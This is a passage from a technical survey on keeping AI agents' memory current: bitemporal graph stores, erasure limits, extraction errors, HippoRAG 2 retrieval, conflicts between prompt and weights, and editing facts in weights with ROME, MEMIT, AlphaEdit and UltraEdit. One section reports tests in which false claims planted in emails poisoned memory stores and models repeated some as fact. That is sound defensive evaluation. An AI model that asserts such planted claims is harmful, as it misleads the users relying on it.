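Supersession keeps old values on purpose, so a firm can't use it to comply with a court order to erase Lind's home address. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the delete operation ends a record's valid time and transaction time but keeps every version of the record. After a deletion, the address no longer appears in ordinary answers, but a query about an earlier date still returns it.

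The firm would have to remove every version, and even that may not be enough. Under W3C's rules, deleting a triple leaves any statements about it in place. If the graph also records that the staff directory lists (Ada Lind, home address, 14 Elm Road), that record still contains the address. SodaMem keeps the source text for each fact, the original conversation and a search index, all of which could also contain the address. If two stores hold copies of the same graph, deleting the address from one may not delete it from the other.

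Even so, developers can list these places and check each one, which they can't do with a model's weights. But after real deletion, the store can no longer reconstruct its past answers about Lind's address. The firm could keep a note of when it erased a record, provided the note doesn't reveal what the record contained.

### Errors when a language model writes the triples

Volunteers and programs write Wikidata's statements, but many newer stores use a language model to extract facts from articles or conversations. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats extraction as a separate stage before storage, and the guarantees of set algebra don't cover that stage.

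Suppose an article from 12 February 2026 reads, "Tomas Reyes, who has led the Oslo office since 2023, will take over from Ada Lind next month." A model could overlook "will" and record that Reyes has already succeeded Lind. It could also record 2023 as the start of his new job. If it processes the article in April and counts "next month" from that day, it will date the succession to May instead of March.

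SodaMem has two safeguards. It stores the date of each conversation so that it can turn phrases like "next month" into dates, and it marks any phrases it can't resolve. It also requires the model to point to the words that support each fact, and rejects the fact if those words don't occur in the source. This check catches invented evidence but not misreadings. All three mistakes about Reyes would pass, because the words they rest on are in the article. Even a 1% error rate would leave each user with about five wrong facts on average, since SodaMem's test store held 235,840 facts for 500 users.

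*Knowing the Store* (2026) tested how well Graphiti, a released system, recorded changes in the lives of three invented people. The test used 137 short episodes containing ten known cases where one fact replaced another. Graphiti's records matched two of the ten under the chosen standard, five under a slightly looser one and six under a much looser one. Most of the facts it marked as replaced were not among the ten.

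Missing dates explain part of this. Graphiti can close an old fact only if both the old and the new fact have a valid time, and about a tenth of its records had none. Another problem was that one record had an end date earlier than its start date. The test was small and its result depended heavily on the matching standard, but missing dates would cause problems under any standard. If the model enters Reyes without a start date, Lind's record stays open and the graph shows two current chief executives for Norvane. Adding correct facts about other firms won't fix this, because each addition leaves the existing records unchanged.

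## Getting the current fact from the graph into the answer

A chatbot can still answer "Lind" when the graph it uses holds the right record about Reyes. To answer correctly, software has to find that record among thousands of others and put it in the prompt. The model then has to base its answer on the record, even if its weights make another name more likely.

### How HippoRAG 2 searches a graph

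Most retrieval systems search by similarity. An embedding model turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The system scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the question's, which is 1 for identical directions, and fetches the passages with the highest scores.

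This works well when one passage contains the whole answer. It is less reliable for a question like "Which university did Norvane's chief executive attend?" One article may report Reyes's appointment, while another says that he studied in Bergen but never mentions Norvane, and so has little in common with the question.

HippoRAG 2, which Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) present in *From RAG to Memory*, looks for such articles through a knowledge graph. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation.) It builds the graph in advance:

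1. A language model extracts triples from each passage. Every subject and object becomes a node, and the relation becomes a link between them.
2. An embedding model compares the names of the nodes and links any two with a similarity above 0.8. "Norvane" and "Norvane Group" would probably get such a link but remain separate nodes.
3. Each passage becomes a node too, linked to every name that came from it.

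The remaining steps run when someone asks a question:

4. The embedding model picks the five triples most similar to the whole question.
5. A language model discards the irrelevant ones.
6. The subjects and objects of the remaining triples, at most five of them, get starting weights. Every passage also gets a much smaller one, based on its similarity to the question.
7. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank spreads the weight along the links.
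8. The passages that end up with the most weight go into the prompt, and a language model answers from them.

If step 5 leaves no triples, the system falls back on ordinary similarity search.

### A small PageRank example

Suppose a walker moves around the graph at random. At each step it follows a link from its current node with probability $d$, and otherwise jumps back to one of the starting nodes. The score of a node $v$ is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

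$$p_v = (1-d)\,s_v + d\sum_{u}\frac{p_u}{\deg(u)}$$

Here $s_v$ is the node's share of the starting weight, the sum covers every node $u$ linked to $v$, and $\deg(u)$ is the number of links $u$ has. HippoRAG 2 sets $d$ to 0.5.

Take a graph built from only the two articles about Reyes. Step 5 keeps the triple (Norvane, chief executive, Tomas Reyes), so Norvane and Reyes each start with half of the weight. Leaving out the small starting weights of the articles, the scores are:

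| Node | Linked to | Starting weight | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Reyes | Norvane, Bergen, both articles | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| Norvane | Reyes, appointment article | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Appointment article | Norvane, Reyes | 0 | 0.133 |
| University of Bergen | Reyes, article on his studies | 0 | 0.067 |
| Article on his studies | Reyes, Bergen | 0 | 0.067 |

The article on his studies gets 0.05 from Reyes (half of 0.4, split four ways) and 0.017 from Bergen (half of 0.067, split two ways). An article about the education of another firm's chief executive gets nothing from the walk if it has no path to Norvane or Reyes, even though it might resemble the question more closely.

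Gutiérrez and colleagues report what two methods retrieved for the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" Similarity search returned passages about Hort, a park called Horton and the English county of Hertfordshire. HippoRAG 2 also returned passages about Hort and the park, but its third passage was about Montebello, the village where Hort was born, and included the county's name.

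### What the graph improves, and what a new document changes

Gutiérrez and colleagues compared the system with NV-Embed-v2, the strongest embedding model they tested, and with GraphRAG, an earlier method that uses a graph to write summaries of the stored text. Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions in every case. The scores, out of 100, measure the word overlap between the answer given and the correct one.

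| Kind of question | Benchmark | No retrieval | Similarity search | GraphRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | NaturalQuestions | 54.9 | 61.9 | 46.9 | 63.3 |
| Factual | PopQA | 32.5 | 55.7 | 48.1 | 56.2 |
| Associative | MuSiQue | 26.1 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Associative | 2WikiMultihopQA | 42.8 | 61.5 | 58.6 | 71.0 |
| Associative | HotpotQA | 47.3 | 75.3 | 68.6 | 75.5 |
| Associative | LV-Eval | 6.0 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
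| Sense-making | NarrativeQA | 12.9 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 25.9 |

Associative questions require facts from several passages, and sense-making questions are about whole novels. On associative questions, HippoRAG 2 gained about 4 points on average over similarity search, mostly from one benchmark. The paper's headline figure of 7% seems to refer to retrieval, since on three of these benchmarks the share of needed passages ranked in the top five rose by about 7 points. On factual and sense-making questions, HippoRAG 2's main achievement is avoiding the harm that adding a graph did in earlier systems.

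The graph search also makes mistakes. Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which the system missed at least one needed passage. In 26, none of the starting names left after the filter in step 5 came from the right passages. In half of the 100, at least half of the starting names came from the right passages, but PageRank still ranked other passages higher.

Adding a document means running steps 1 to 3 on it, which doesn't require retraining the language model and leaves the existing triples unchanged. Extraction took about 1.1 seconds per passage with Llama 3.3 70B on four high-end GPUs, and GPT-4o mini could process all 11,656 passages of one collection for under $2.

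However, the new links change the ranking of older passages. If someone adds an article saying that Reyes plays golf, Reyes has six links instead of four. Each neighbour then gets a smaller share, and the score of the article on his studies falls from 0.067 to 0.044. The golf article also scores 0.044. No existing record has changed, but enough articles about Reyes could push the one about Bergen out of the prompt.

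### Why similarity search returns old values

"Norvane's chief executive is Ada Lind" and "Norvane's chief executive is Tomas Reyes" differ only in the name. The question "Who runs Norvane?" is about equally similar to both, so similarity search tends to return both.

PageRank doesn't solve this. Suppose the graph also contains an article on Lind's appointment and another on her studies, and the filter keeps both chief executive triples with equal scores. Lind's half of the graph then has the same structure as Reyes's, so her two articles get exactly the same weight as his.

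A system could try to detect a changed fact when a new statement arrives by checking how similar it is to the stored one. Neeraj Yadav tested this in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*. The average cosine was 0.812 for 22 pairs in which one statement contradicted the other, and 0.800 for 32 pairs in which one restated the other. The sample is too small to show that contradictions are generally closer, but the two groups overlapped almost completely, with cosines from about 0.5 to 1 in both. Rewording a sentence can change its embedding as much as replacing the one value that matters. Even at the best cut-off, only two thirds of the pairs above it were restatements.

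When Yadav's system, MemStrata, recognises a clean triple, it matches facts by subject and relation, as SodaMem does, rather than by similarity. It retires the old value before any search. Yadav tested it on four sets of 20 to 30 changed facts about software, such as a timeout that went from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds. MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly, while ordinary retrieval answered 20% to 47%.

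Ordinary retrieval scored so low partly because the model often declined to answer. It attempted only 6 of 20 questions about changed settings. When Yadav required an answer, the model's accuracy rose to between 63% and 85%, and it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time.

The design of the comparison strongly favours MemStrata, which Yadav's company sells. Each fact followed a template, and its old and new versions differed only in one value. Only MemStrata used the order in which the versions had arrived. With ordinary retrieval, nothing in the prompt showed which was newer. MemStrata correctly superseded about 97% of the old facts on these templates, but on messier text its extraction succeeded only about 44% of the time. The tests are good evidence that removing an old value prevents stale answers, but they don't show how often the system would notice a change reported in ordinary prose.

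Li and colleagues, whose system estimates how quickly each kind of fact tends to change, keep the old fact but lower its rank. They take HippoRAG's similarity and PageRank score, $S_{\text{sem}}$, and adjust it by how well the fact fits the date of the question, $S_{\text{time}}$:

$$S = S_{\text{sem}}\,(1 + 0.3\,S_{\text{time}})$$

If the facts about Lind and Reyes both have a first score of 0.8, and their scores for fit to April 2026 are 0.1 and 0.9, their combined scores are 0.82 and 1.02. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a fact with the right date but the wrong topic stays near the bottom. This method only reorders what HippoRAG has already found, so it can't recover a missing article. The old fact may also still end up in the prompt despite its lower rank.

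### When the prompt contains both values

A system could instead put both values in the prompt, mark which is newer and leave the choice to the model. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, a set of tests that includes a task of this kind. The model gets a long list of numbered statements, some of which contradict earlier ones, and is told that higher numbers are newer.

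In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used 74 of these questions to measure the effect of one outdated statement. One version of each prompt contained the newest statement about the question and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both models scored 100% without the outdated statement. With it, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 44.6% and the larger Qwen3-14B to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the old value.

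Raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions from 45% to 32%, although the prompt contained the newest statement every time.

The benchmark's new facts are false in the real world, which complicates these results. One statement replaces Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a model may answer "Beaumarchais" because it learned that in training. Both models answered "Kyd" when the prompt didn't mention Beaumarchais, so knowledge in the weights wasn't enough on its own to make them answer "Beaumarchais". It may still have made them more likely to repeat the old statement when the prompt included it. Testing with invented firms like Norvane would avoid this problem.

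A model may use an outdated fact even when the fact includes an explicit end date. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave models stored facts about a user along with a request. The models used 59 or 60 of 60 facts whose stated end month had already passed. They used nearly every fact in this task, whatever its wording, so the result reflects their readiness to use what is in the prompt more than their understanding of dates.

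Panthi and colleagues also found that the model writing the notes can drop wording that suggests a fact may be temporary. Given "I am working at Corvida", it often recorded that the user "works at Corvida", which sounds more permanent. Three models did this in 210 of 381 pairs of statements while leaving the matching "I work at" statement as it was. They never made only the opposite change, from "I work at" to "is working at".

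For a question about the present, software can avoid these problems by checking the dates and passing on only the record valid today. Questions about the past need the history, and its format may matter. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared two systems. One was a graph that showed the model each dated version as a separate link, and the other wrote the earlier value into the text of the current record. For Norvane, the second format might read "Tomas Reyes, who took over from Ada Lind on 1 March 2026". The model correctly answered 72 of 81 questions about past values with the separate links and 79 with the plain text.

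Spencer attributes the gap to the links, which put old values back in front of the model. That explanation is incomplete, because an old value was the right answer to these questions. The model may have had trouble choosing between versions. The gap is also only seven answers, with each question asked three times, and the two systems differed in how they wrote and retrieved records. The result is a reason to test formats, but not to stop storing dated records, since software can turn them into a sentence for the model.

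### How whole memory systems perform

Hu and colleagues ran their test on several memory products and research systems, using histories of about 262,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All the memory and search systems in the table used GPT-4o mini to answer.

| System | Questions about one fact | Questions combining several facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with the whole history in its prompt | 78 | 28 |
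| HippoRAG 2 | 54 | 5 |
| Keyword search | 48 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini with as much recent history as fits | 45 | 5 |
| MemGPT | 28 | 3 |
| Cognee | 28 | 3 |
| Mem0 | 18 | 2 |
| MIRIX | 14 | 2 |
| Zep | 7 | 3 |

Zep, which stores a bi-temporal graph, came last on questions about one fact. To save money, Hu and colleagues fed Zep, Mem0, Cognee and MIRIX the history in pieces of 4,096 tokens instead of the 512 used for the other systems, and the larger pieces may have made extraction harder. The statements also have serial numbers instead of dates, which may not suit a store organised by date. The low scores show that keeping bi-temporal records doesn't guarantee current answers, but given these test conditions, they don't show that such records are a bad idea.

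Much of the difficulty came from the length of the history. The reasoning model o4-mini answered all the single-fact questions correctly when the history was 6,000 tokens long, but only 61% of them when it was 32,000 tokens long. These results are from 2025, and newer models may handle long histories better.

The ranking of systems can also change as the history grows. Spencer generated dated facts about invented users and then had a language model write chats and emails around them, so the right answers were known from the start. Six users had nine-week histories. The "curated summary" in the table is a document of limited size that a language model keeps up to date, and the "layered system" combines such a summary with a graph.

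| System | Correct after three weeks | Correct after nine weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Curated summary | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Similarity search | 75.3% | 74.7% |
| Knowledge graph | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Layered system | 80.2% | 93.2% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 82.4% | 88.9% |

The summary did better than the graph at three weeks but worse at nine. It had to drop old material to stay within its limit, and its accuracy on questions about the earliest events fell from 96% to 72%. The graph dropped nothing and reached 100% on those questions. When a second language model from another company regraded all the answers, the same reversal appeared for each of the six users.

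The second grader, however, ranked the whole history first at nine weeks, slightly ahead of the layered system. Even then the whole history was only about 5,000 tokens, which any current model can read at once, so the test provides little evidence about years of real correspondence. Spencer also publishes an open-source library based on the layered design.

### When the prompt and the weights disagree

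Suppose the software fetches only the article about Reyes, but the model's weights still favour Lind. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict. It uses separate terms for contradictions between two retrieved texts and for weights that produce different answers when a question is reworded.

Earlier studies disagreed about how often models follow a text that contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts a 2021 study in which models kept their own answer about 47% of the time with a 2024 study in which they followed the text about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped one name for another in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the new answer. A model might therefore be less likely to follow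 a retrieved article in which someone has merely replaced "Lind" with "Reyes" than one that describes the succession.

Jeripity Venkata then tested five recent models on 450 facts, each time giving the model a one-sentence statement with the wrong answer. When the statement came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already given its own answer in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. A chatbot that tells a user that Lind runs Norvane and only then searches the web is in the second situation.

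Models were also less likely to follow a statement that contradicted a well-known fact. After committing to an answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the contradicting statement for 84.6% of the least popular subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular. If this pattern holds for real updates, a model would be less likely to use an update about a new chief executive at a famous company than one at Norvane.

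Facts that change may be especially resistant to correction from the prompt. Training text contains several versions of them, which is why *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses changing and disputed facts to study conflicts within the weights. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study which found that whether a fact changes over time predicted resistance better than popularity did. In Jeripity Venkata's own tests, the number of times editors had revised a subject's Wikidata page did not predict resistance once popularity was taken into account. But those tests mostly covered stable facts, such as who directed a film, so they don't show whether changing facts, such as who a company's chief executive is, are more resistant.

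A system that relies on retrieval should also tell the model plainly to answer from the retrieved record. *Task Matters* (2025) tested GPT-5.2 on questions that it should answer from the supplied text, and the model's score fell by about 31 points when the text contradicted what it had learned.

If the weights contain both names, adding a date can help, as it did with the Vietnamese provinces. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases where a model gave an outdated answer even though other prompts could produce the newer one. Putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. The test covered only facts the model had already learned, so a date alone wouldn't help with an appointment made after training ended.

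### When the retrieved text is wrong

Every statement in Jeripity Venkata's test was false, so a model that follows 99% of them will accept an invented successor as readily as the news about Reyes.

Within a single study, a model can rely too much on its own knowledge in one task and too much on the supplied text in another. Jeripity Venkata reports that *Task Matters* also gave GPT-5.2 questions to answer from its own knowledge, and that a plausible false passage cut its accuracy on these from 89.2% to 33.7%. In Jeripity Venkata's own tests, telling models to use their own knowledge made them follow a false statement less often, but they still did so 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The same instruction would also make a model ignore a true update.

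Spencer tested false text written to mislead the system. Some of the emails to the invented users contained made-up claims, such as a demand for payment. The graph recorded each one as a claim by its sender, and the model using it repeated none of them as fact when asked 14 questions about them. With the curated summary, the model asserted a false claim on 2 of the 14. With the whole history in the prompt, it asserted none, probably because the emails still showed who had written them. Fourteen questions are too few to show that a system is safe, and none of the attacks adapted to the defences.

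In a separate test of six emails, when a store kept the emails' claims as plain facts, the model repeated three of them. These were the plausible ones, involving a subscription, an invoice and a sender posing as a known contact. The model did not repeat an absurd claim about a lottery win. Marking a claim "unconfirmed" didn't reliably stop the model from asserting it.

Distrusting other people's messages also causes errors. When Spencer checked that the test questions were answerable, a model given the full history failed 5 of 220 because it declined to assert true facts whose only source was someone else's email, such as a relative's. A Norvane chatbot that accepted news of appointments only from the official company register would reject a forged announcement, but it would also keep naming Lind until the register was updated.

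## How a single fact is edited inside the weights

A chatbot that answers "Reyes" from a retrieved record may still answer "Lind" from its weights when the record is missing. Model editing tries to change the answer a model gives when the prompt doesn't supply the fact. Some editors, such as HoReN, write each fact into added parameters. The editors in this section change a few of the model's original weight matrices, and the best known of them rely on an assumption about where a model stores its facts.

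### A feed-forward layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part computes

$$k = f\bigl(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\bigr), \qquad m = Wk$$

Here $h$ is the model's representation of the token so far, "norm" rescales it, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W$ are weight matrices, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. The layer then adds $m$ to the token's representation.

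Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat $W$ as a memory that pairs keys with values. When the model reads the last token of "Norvane", $k$ is the key for the firm and $m$ is a value that carries facts about it. Attention in later layers copies the information needed to answer the question to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. $W$ works like the one-layer network in the two-key example, except that each value is a long list of numbers instead of a yes or no.

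A model reads from left to right, so the key depends only on the subject and the text before it. "Norvane's chief executive is" and "Norvane's founder is" give the same key at "Norvane". The value for that key has to hold both answers, so an editor that replaces the value to change one fact can damage the other.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues tested this picture with causal tracing, which damages the model's view of the subject and then repairs one place at a time. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

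1. The clean run uses the prompt as it stands. The model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal representations.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. The restored run adds the same noise but puts back one saved representation, at a chosen token and layer.

The "indirect effect" of that representation is how much it raises the probability of the right answer $o$:

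$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single representation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs around the same place recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. When the researchers froze the feed-forward parts at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that the middle feed-forward layers do much of the recall.

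In GPT-J, how strongly tracing links a fact to a layer barely helps predict how well editing the fact in that layer will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that the model already knew, then used the editing method ROME to write a false answer for each fact into nine different layers in turn. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. In layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect.

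ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible gain in every layer except the last, so there may have been little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing did hardly better with other editing methods and goals. It added almost nothing even for erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should help most.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some do. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override the others. If that's right, an edit that stops a model from giving Lind's home address may leave the address in other layers. Tracing remains useful for studying how a model recalls facts. It also identified the right token to edit, since ROME works best on average at the subject's last token. The experiments covered short factual prompts and two models with at most 6 billion weights.

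### ROME and MEMIT

ROME, short for "rank-one model editing", comes from the same 2022 paper as causal tracing. To replace Lind with Reyes, it takes three steps:

1. It finds the key $k_*$ by running the model on 50 short random texts followed by "Norvane" and averaging the keys at the last token.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The chief executive of Norvane is" with "Tomas Reyes". The search also tries to keep the model's predictions after "Norvane is a" unchanged, so that the model still treats Norvane as a firm. This step changes no weights.
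3. It changes $W$ so that the key $k_*$ returns the value $v_*$.

Many changes to $W$ would do this, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the old keys least. If $W$ already fits the old facts as well as it can, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\|\Delta K\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ are the old keys, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The solution is

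$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}, \qquad r = v_* - Wk_*, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

Here $r$ is the error on the new fact. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $r$, so the edited layer returns the intended value. The matrix $C$ measures how heavily the old keys use each direction. Nobody can list all of a model's keys, so the researchers estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. If the old keys used every direction equally, $\Delta$ would be the plain correction from the two-key example, which moves the weights along the new key. Otherwise, $C^{-1}$ tilts the change towards directions that the old keys use less.

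In the two-key example, training on the 2025 question set the weights to (1, 0), and the answer to the 2026 question, with key (0.8, 0.6), was off by 1.8. Suppose a sample of old keys contains (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. ROME then adds (−0.69, −2.08) to the weights. The 2026 answer becomes −1, the correct value. The 2025 answer falls to 0.31, which is still a yes, whereas the plain correction lowered the 2025 answer to −0.44.

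Averaging over random beginnings makes an edit hold whatever text comes before "Norvane", including "In 2025". Words after "Norvane" can't affect its key. This may help explain why the ROME-edited model in Yin and colleagues' tests so rarely gave the former value when asked for it.

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together by looking for the best compromise between old and new facts. Let $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. The method assumes that pre-training left $W$ as the least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means that

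$$WK_0K_0^{\top} = M_0K_0^{\top}$$

The best fit to old and new pairs together has to satisfy

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}) = M_0K_0^{\top}+M_1K_1^{\top}$$

Subtracting the old condition from the new one cancels $M_0$ and leaves

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1-WK_1, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$$

$R$ holds the errors on all the new facts. Because $M_0$ no longer appears in the formula, computing the edit requires only the directions the old keys use, not the old facts themselves. In practice $C_0$ is $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^{\top}$ over sampled text, where $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old facts get.

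For a single fact in one layer, MEMIT's change is in the same direction as ROME's but is too small to correct the answer fully. With the same five old keys, it would move the 2026 answer only from +0.8 to +0.18, which is still wrong. If the old keys counted a tenth as much, the 2026 answer would reach −0.71, but the 2025 answer would fall from +0.76 to +0.42.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes to each layer tend to do less damage. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It computes a target representation for "Norvane" after layer 8, then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current representation and the target, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on. It recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because each edit changes the keys in the layers above.

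A batch can't contain two objects for the same subject and relation. To keep both Lind and Reyes in the model, an editor would have to include the dates in the relation.

### AlphaEdit and the price of protection

ROME and MEMIT let old answers move a little with every edit, and over a long sequence these movements add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restrict each change to directions that the old keys don't use. They take keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as $K_0$ and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. These are directions at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the keys use it. If the columns of $\hat U$ are the directions with an eigenvalue of zero, then

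$$P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}, \qquad PK_0 = 0, \qquad (W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Multiplying by $P$ keeps only the part of a change that lies in the free directions. Whatever $\Delta$ is, the layer still returns its old value for every listed key. The method then chooses $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-M_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

These terms measure the error on the new facts, the size of the change and the disturbance to earlier edits, whose keys are in $K_p$. The change the method applies is

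$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is close to MEMIT's formula, and $P$ needs computing only once.

In the two-key example, protecting (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) as the only free direction. Without the penalty on size, which would stop the change short, the weights go from (1, 0) to (1, −3), and both answers are right. But the new key (0.8, 0.6) has a component of only 0.6 in the free direction, so correcting an error of 1.8 takes a change of length 1.8 / 0.6 = 3.

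Suppose the model also has to answer "Does Lind sit on Norvane's board in April 2026?" The right answer is yes, its key is (0.6, 0.8), and nobody listed that key for protection. The table shows how each rule affects all three answers.

| Rule | Change to the weights | Length of change | Ran Norvane in 2025? (yes, +1) | Runs it in April 2026? (no, −1) | On the board in April 2026? (yes, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
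| No edit | none | 0 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Plain correction | (−1.44, −1.08) | 1.8 | −0.44 | −1 | −1.13 |
| ROME | (−0.69, −2.08) | 2.2 | +0.31 | −1 | −1.48 |
| MEMIT, low weight on old keys | (−0.58, −1.74) | 1.8 | +0.42 | −0.71 | −1.14 |
| Projection | (0, −3) | 3 | +1 | −1 | −1.8 |

After every edit, the model answers the board question wrongly. The projection causes the largest error, moving that answer by 2.4, compared with 1.73 for the plain correction. It preserves the answer for the listed fact but shifts the answer for an unlisted neighbour further. The more the new key overlaps with the protected keys, the larger the change has to be, and a key that lies entirely in protected directions can't be edited at all.

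A real model has thousands of directions, and an unlisted key is also safe if it is a combination of listed ones, so a broad sample from Wikipedia may protect many facts that it doesn't contain. The protection is only approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice and AlphaEdit treats every direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less as free. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits only with a penalty, which a later edit can outweigh. It also computes $P$ from the original model. Edits in lower layers alter the keys in higher ones, so the listed keys may gradually stop matching those the edited model uses.

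### Learned editors and running averages

Other editing methods start from the gradient that ordinary training would use. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is a column times a row, $g h^{\top}$, where $h$ is the matrix's input and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient for a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix can therefore be described by 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) presented in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trains small networks to turn $h$ and $g$ into a better update. The training rewards correct answers to reworded questions and penalises changes to unrelated answers.

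Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UltraEdit* that the trained networks stay fixed while each edit changes the model, so the networks fit it less and less well. Their method uses $h$ and $g$ without a trained editor. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation for every entry of both lists over all edits so far, then subtracts the mean from the entry and divides by the standard deviation. If an entry averaged 2.0 over 900 edits and averages 3.0 over the next 100, the running mean moves to 2.1.

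With tildes for the normalised lists and $\eta$ for the step size, UltraEdit sets a target $v_i$ for each edit $i$ and solves for the change in one step:

$$v_i = -\eta\,\|\tilde h_i\|^2\,\tilde g_i, \qquad \Delta = VH^{\top}(HH^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $V$ are the targets, and the columns of $H$ are the inputs before normalisation. $\lambda$, which is 1 in UltraEdit, limits the size of the change. On Llama 3 8B, UltraEdit takes about 0.07 seconds per edit, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

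The formula looks like MEMIT's with $\lambda I$ in place of $C_0$. Gu and colleagues argue that normalisation makes the two equivalent, because keys spread equally across all directions would give a $C_0$ proportional to $I$. This is an analogy at best, because the running averages come from the edits and not from the model's old knowledge, rescaling entries one by one doesn't remove the correlations between them, and $H$ isn't normalised. For a single edit, the change points along that edit's own key, as the plain correction does. Any protection for old facts has to come from the size of the changes and how they combine.

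Without normalisation, the edits did almost nothing, probably because the raw gradients were too small for the chosen step size. Over three models and 20,000 edits, reliability fell from 84% to 36%, which is also the models' average score before any editing, according to the figures in *More Edits, More Stable* by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026). The scores for generalisation and locality also match the unedited models almost exactly, so the drop doesn't show how much normalisation protects the model. Freezing the running averages damaged the models, reducing reliability to 1% and accuracy on unrelated questions to almost zero. This is better evidence that an editor has to keep tracking the model as it changes.

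### Why successive updates stop piling up

Ma and colleagues explain what the tracking does and build an improved version, StableEdit. They split each gradient into a mean $\mu$, which all edits share, and a part $\zeta$ specific to one edit. The shared part causes trouble because it pushes the weights in the same direction every time. Suppose two edits have gradients (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), with a shared part of (2, 0, 0). The cosine between the gradients is 0.8. Subtracting the shared part leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. Over 1,000 such edits, the shared parts would add up to a shift of length 2,000, whereas individual parts at right angles to one another would add up to only about 32.

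UltraEdit rescales each entry separately. StableEdit also removes the correlations between entries, which is called full whitening:

$$\tilde g = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(g-\hat\mu)$$

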